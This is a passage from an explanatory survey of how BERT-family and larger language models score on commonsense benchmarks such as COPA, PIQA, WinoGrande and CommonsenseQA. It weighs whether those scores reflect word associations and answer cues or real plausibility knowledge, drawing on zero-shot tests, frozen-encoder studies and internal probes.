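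The strong results mostly come from tasks that reduce to comparing two nearly identical sentences. In a Winograd schema, both candidate names already appear in the sentence, so the rarity of a word matters less. In Social IQA, the candidates are separate phrases, and their wording can easily affect the model's choice more than their meaning does. A RoBERTa model with extra training on questions generated from knowledge bases scored 63.2% on Social IQA, 15 points above ALBERT.

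The two WinoGrande figures are 14.6 points apart. The largest training set, unlike the development set, includes the sentences that the AFLite filter rejected. ALBERT had no WinoGrande labels to learn from, so label cues can't be why it found the rejected sentences easier. The filter evidently removed many sentences that a model can solve from pretraining alone, whether through knowledge or word associations.

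Zero-shot scoring has no training settings to tune, but the results still depend on how researchers prepare the text. Abramson and Emami compared three versions of the same Winograd schemas. The versions differed in details such as stray spaces and missing capitals. ALBERT scored between 79.6% and 81.0% depending on the version, and RoBERTa-large between 69.4% and 76.8%.

Abramson and Emami also wrote ten pairs of sentences in which changing a word leaves the answer the same. For example, in "people are supposed to take salt tablets when they sweat a lot", "they" still means people if "a lot" becomes "a little". Four BERT-family models fine-tuned on WinoGrande scored 45% to 55% on these 20 sentences, while ALBERT-xxlarge without fine-tuning scored 80%. Fine-tuning may have taught the four models to switch answers whenever the key word changes. But Zhou and colleagues found that models without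 fine-tuning tend to give both versions of a sentence the same answer, which lowers their scores on Winograd schemas but helps them here. With only ten pairs, the result is also very noisy, and Abramson and Emami concede that such a small test means little by itself.

### Frozen encoders on COPA

In their 2019 study of COPA, Kavumba and colleagues tried a compromise between zero-shot scoring and fine-tuning. They froze the encoder's weights and trained only a simple classifier on its output vectors. They also tried BERT's pretrained next-sentence predictor without further training, choosing the alternative it rated as the more likely continuation.

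| Method | Training data | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, frozen | COPA | 71.7% | 80.5% | 66.3% |
| BERT-large, frozen | Balanced COPA | 70.5% | 72.6% | 69.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, frozen | COPA | 76.4% | 79.6% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa-large, frozen | Balanced COPA | 76.7% | 73.3% | 78.8% |
| BERT-base, next sentence | none | 66.4% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| BERT-large, next sentence | none | 65.0% | 66.9% | 62.1% |

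Kavumba and colleagues conclude that the pretrained models are already well equipped for the task. Frozen BERT-large comes within five points of its fine-tuned score, but frozen RoBERTa-large falls 11 points short of its own.

A classifier trained on top of a frozen encoder still picks up cues, because it learns from COPA's labels. The gap between easy and hard items is 14 points for frozen BERT-large, compared with 12 after fine-tuning. Balancing the training data shrinks the frozen model's gap to 3.5 points. The encoder's vectors preserve enough information about individual words for a simple classifier to use those words as cues.

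Next-sentence prediction avoids this problem, and its scores are clearly above chance. They are also about the same as the 65.4% that an older system got by counting how often words occur together. BERT may have been doing something similar, since a model can learn next-sentence prediction largely by matching topics.

### When the right answer is simply likelier text

In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Xiang Lorraine Li and colleagues tested Gopher on three benchmarks besides HellaSwag, scoring the answers with and without the question. Gopher is far larger than any BERT-family model, but it too was not fine-tuned.

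| Benchmark | Guessing | Answers only | With the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| Social IQA | 33% | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% |

They argue that the gain from adding the question is a better measure of commonsense than the full score. On PIQA, that gain is only seven points. The answers-only score also rises with model size, from 60.2% at 44 million parameters to 73.2%, so a larger model can score higher on PIQA without getting much better at matching solutions to goals.

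Gopher's 73.2% is almost identical to the 73.5% that RoBERTa scored on PIQA without the goals, a score that Branco and colleagues could not trace to any word cues. Gopher's result suggests that RoBERTa could score this well because PIQA's correct solutions are often more probable as text than the wrong ones, a difference that a model can detect without PIQA's labels. Some are more probable because they make sense, such as inflating a bag rather than a tin can.

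Li and colleagues also found that the question format and scoring formula could change zero-shot results by up to 19 points. A low zero-shot score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge.

Porada, Suleman and Cheung (2019), in *Can a Gorilla Ride a Camel?*, tested whether a model can learn physical plausibility from the events people write about. A gorilla riding a camel is probably absent from most text even though it is plausible, while a lake riding a camel is absent because it is nonsense. Their test used 3,062 subject–verb–object triples, half of them plausible and half implausible, such as "bottle-contain-elephant".

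Researchers trained BERT-large without plausibility labels by having it distinguish six million different Wikipedia triples from random combinations of words. It scored 63% on the plausibility test, where guessing gives 50%. When trained on 2.5 million triples from a noisier web collection, it scored 56%. In 78% of its errors, the Wikipedia-trained model accepted an implausible event. Random combinations are often obvious nonsense, so learning to reject them may not prepare a model to reject an implausible event such as an elephant being in a bottle. The model also had to judge each event alone, whereas ComVE presents pairs, so the 63% is not directly comparable with BERT's 70% on ComVE.

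BERT reached 89% when it was instead trained on labelled triples from the same collection as the test. An earlier system that used hand-labelled features such as size and weight had reached 76%. But every word in the test triples had also appeared in training, each verb about 18 times, so BERT could have learned which words usually occur in plausible events, a concern Porada and colleagues also raise. The difference between 63% and 89% has the same possible explanations as the gains on ComVE.

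### Is knowing which words go together commonsense?

One view is that the word patterns a model learns are partly knowledge of the world, because people write about the world. For example, "elephant" rarely appears near "fridge" because elephants are rarely near fridges. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) point out in *Event knowledge in large language models* that people also learn much of what they know about events from others' descriptions, and that knowing what usually happens helps a reader predict the next word.

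The opposing view is that text is too unreliable a record for judging plausibility. Porada's thesis defines plausibility by what is likely in the world, not what is likely in text. The two differ because people seldom write down the obvious and like to report the unusual. Porada and colleagues cite a count from a web collection in which "carrot" occurred as the subject of "laugh" 855 times and "manservant" never did, although some of the 855 were counting errors.

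Association is surely part of commonsense, but people can also judge events they have never read about. The informative test items are therefore those where association gives no answer or the wrong one.

Kauf and colleagues tested five models, including BERT and RoBERTa without fine-tuning, on pairs of sentences that use the same words in different roles, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". A model can't tell these apart just by associating "teacher", "bought" and "laptop". The models almost always scored the possible event higher. They were less reliable, though still above chance, when both events were possible but one was unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Their scores were largely consistent between active and passive versions of a sentence, but less consistent when words were replaced with synonyms.

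This rules out the crudest kind of word-matching, but a model could still succeed with a slightly better rule, that buyers are usually people, which requires no knowledge of teachers or laptops. The nanny pairs are harder because both nouns refer to people who could tutor. A follow-up paper, *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, Lenci and colleagues, 2024), tested three newer models with seven billion parameters. The models gave the plausible sentence the higher probability in 93% to 97% of the laptop pairs and 71% to 82% of the nanny pairs. Asking the models directly was less reliable. One version of Mistral scored 84% on the nanny pairs with one wording of the question and 50% with another.

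*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models prefer an unlikely but possible sentence to an impossible one that contains a word related to the context. For example, a car could get a parking ticket from an explorer but not from a brake, although "brake" is more closely related to cars. On 154 such English pairs, none of the tested models did better than chance, and many preferred the impossible sentence. Larger models did no better. The models did much better when the impossible word was unrelated to the context, such as "stamp" in the sentence about the car. The paper also cites an earlier study in which BERT and RoBERTa did not consistently prefer a sweater stuffed with leaves to one filled with water as a substitute for a pillow.

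*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion, using items that were not designed to set word association against possibility. One set completes "chilling a drink using" with "ice" (probable), "snow" (improbable), "fire" (impossible) and "yesterday" (inconceivable). Probabilities from GPT-2 and Llama 3 models separated the four categories and predicted people's ratings of how likely the events were, while those from a non-neural baseline did not. The models' probabilities therefore carry a good deal of information about plausibility, but the effect of a word related to the context can outweigh it.

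*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) tested native speakers and three language models on Turkish sentences in which a clause can describe either of two nouns. Making one reading more plausible raised the share of native speakers who chose it by 38.9 percentage points. The same change affected the models much less, and it shifted one of them in the wrong direction in part of the comparison.

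### Evidence from inside the models

If related words can distort a model's probabilities, its internal vectors may be a better place to look for knowledge. In *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020) examined BERT's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other token in a layer. BERT-base has 144 attention heads, each with its own weights. For CommonsenseQA questions, they checked how often the answer attended most strongly to the question word that ConceptNet links to it, such as "bird" when the answer is "countryside".

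Before fine-tuning, the best head did this 46.8% of the time, compared with 10.5% for random attention. Fine-tuning raised it only to 49.2%. The average over all heads was much closer to random, at 12.4% before and 17.4% after. Random attention is an easy baseline to beat, because the linked word is usually an important noun. A head that favours important nouns would beat it even if it encoded nothing about birds.

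Cui and colleagues then compared the five candidate answers and found that, after fine-tuning, BERT chose the one with the strongest link to the question word 45.9% of the time, averaged over the 12 heads of the top layer (chance is 20%). BERT answered 20.9% of questions correctly when none of those heads favoured the right answer, and all 36 questions correctly when all 12 did. Removing the heads with the strongest links also hurt accuracy more than removing others, which is better evidence than these correlations that BERT used them.

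These links can't be the whole explanation, because CommonsenseQA's design gives three of the five candidates the same ConceptNet relation to the question word. A bird can be in a cage, on a windowsill or in the countryside, and the model must use the rest of the question to choose. To check for simple association, Cui and colleagues counted how often each candidate appeared with the question word in a million Wikipedia articles. The right answer had the highest count in only 18.2% of cases. BERT could still have used a subtler association than this count measures.

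BERT scored 39.2% on CommonsenseQA with a frozen encoder and a trained output layer, and 58.6% after full fine-tuning. The answer choices alone give very little indication of which one is correct, so most of the frozen model's 19 points over chance probably reflect some use of the question. Frozen BERT did better with vectors from higher layers, and fine-tuning strengthened the links mainly in those layers, which fits the idea that fine-tuning makes existing knowledge easier to use.

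Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, offer more direct support for that idea, though in newer models that generate text. They took pairs such as baking a cake in an oven and in a freezer, recorded the model's vector at each sentence's final full stop, and averaged the differences between the two vectors over many pairs. This gives a direction $\bar{v}$ in the model's vector space. For a new pair with vectors $r_1$ and $r_2$, the method judges the first event more plausible if

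$$r_1 \cdot \bar{v} > r_2 \cdot \bar{v}$$

In models with at least two billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probability on every distinction tested. It also worked on sentences of the explorer-and-brake kind, where probability fails. The method uses labels to find the direction, but it was tested on other datasets with other kinds of violation, so cues from the first dataset are unlikely to explain the result. These models apparently contained information about plausibility that their word predictions obscured.

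The results were much less clear below two billion parameters, and BERT-large has 340 million. In the small models, sentence probability worked better for separating probable from inconceivable events. Kauf and colleagues, who studied models ranging from BERT to the far larger MPT, did find that plausibility was an organising dimension of the internal vectors. A fine-tuned BERT could therefore use some information about plausibility from pretraining, but these findings don't establish how much of its ComVE score depends on that information.
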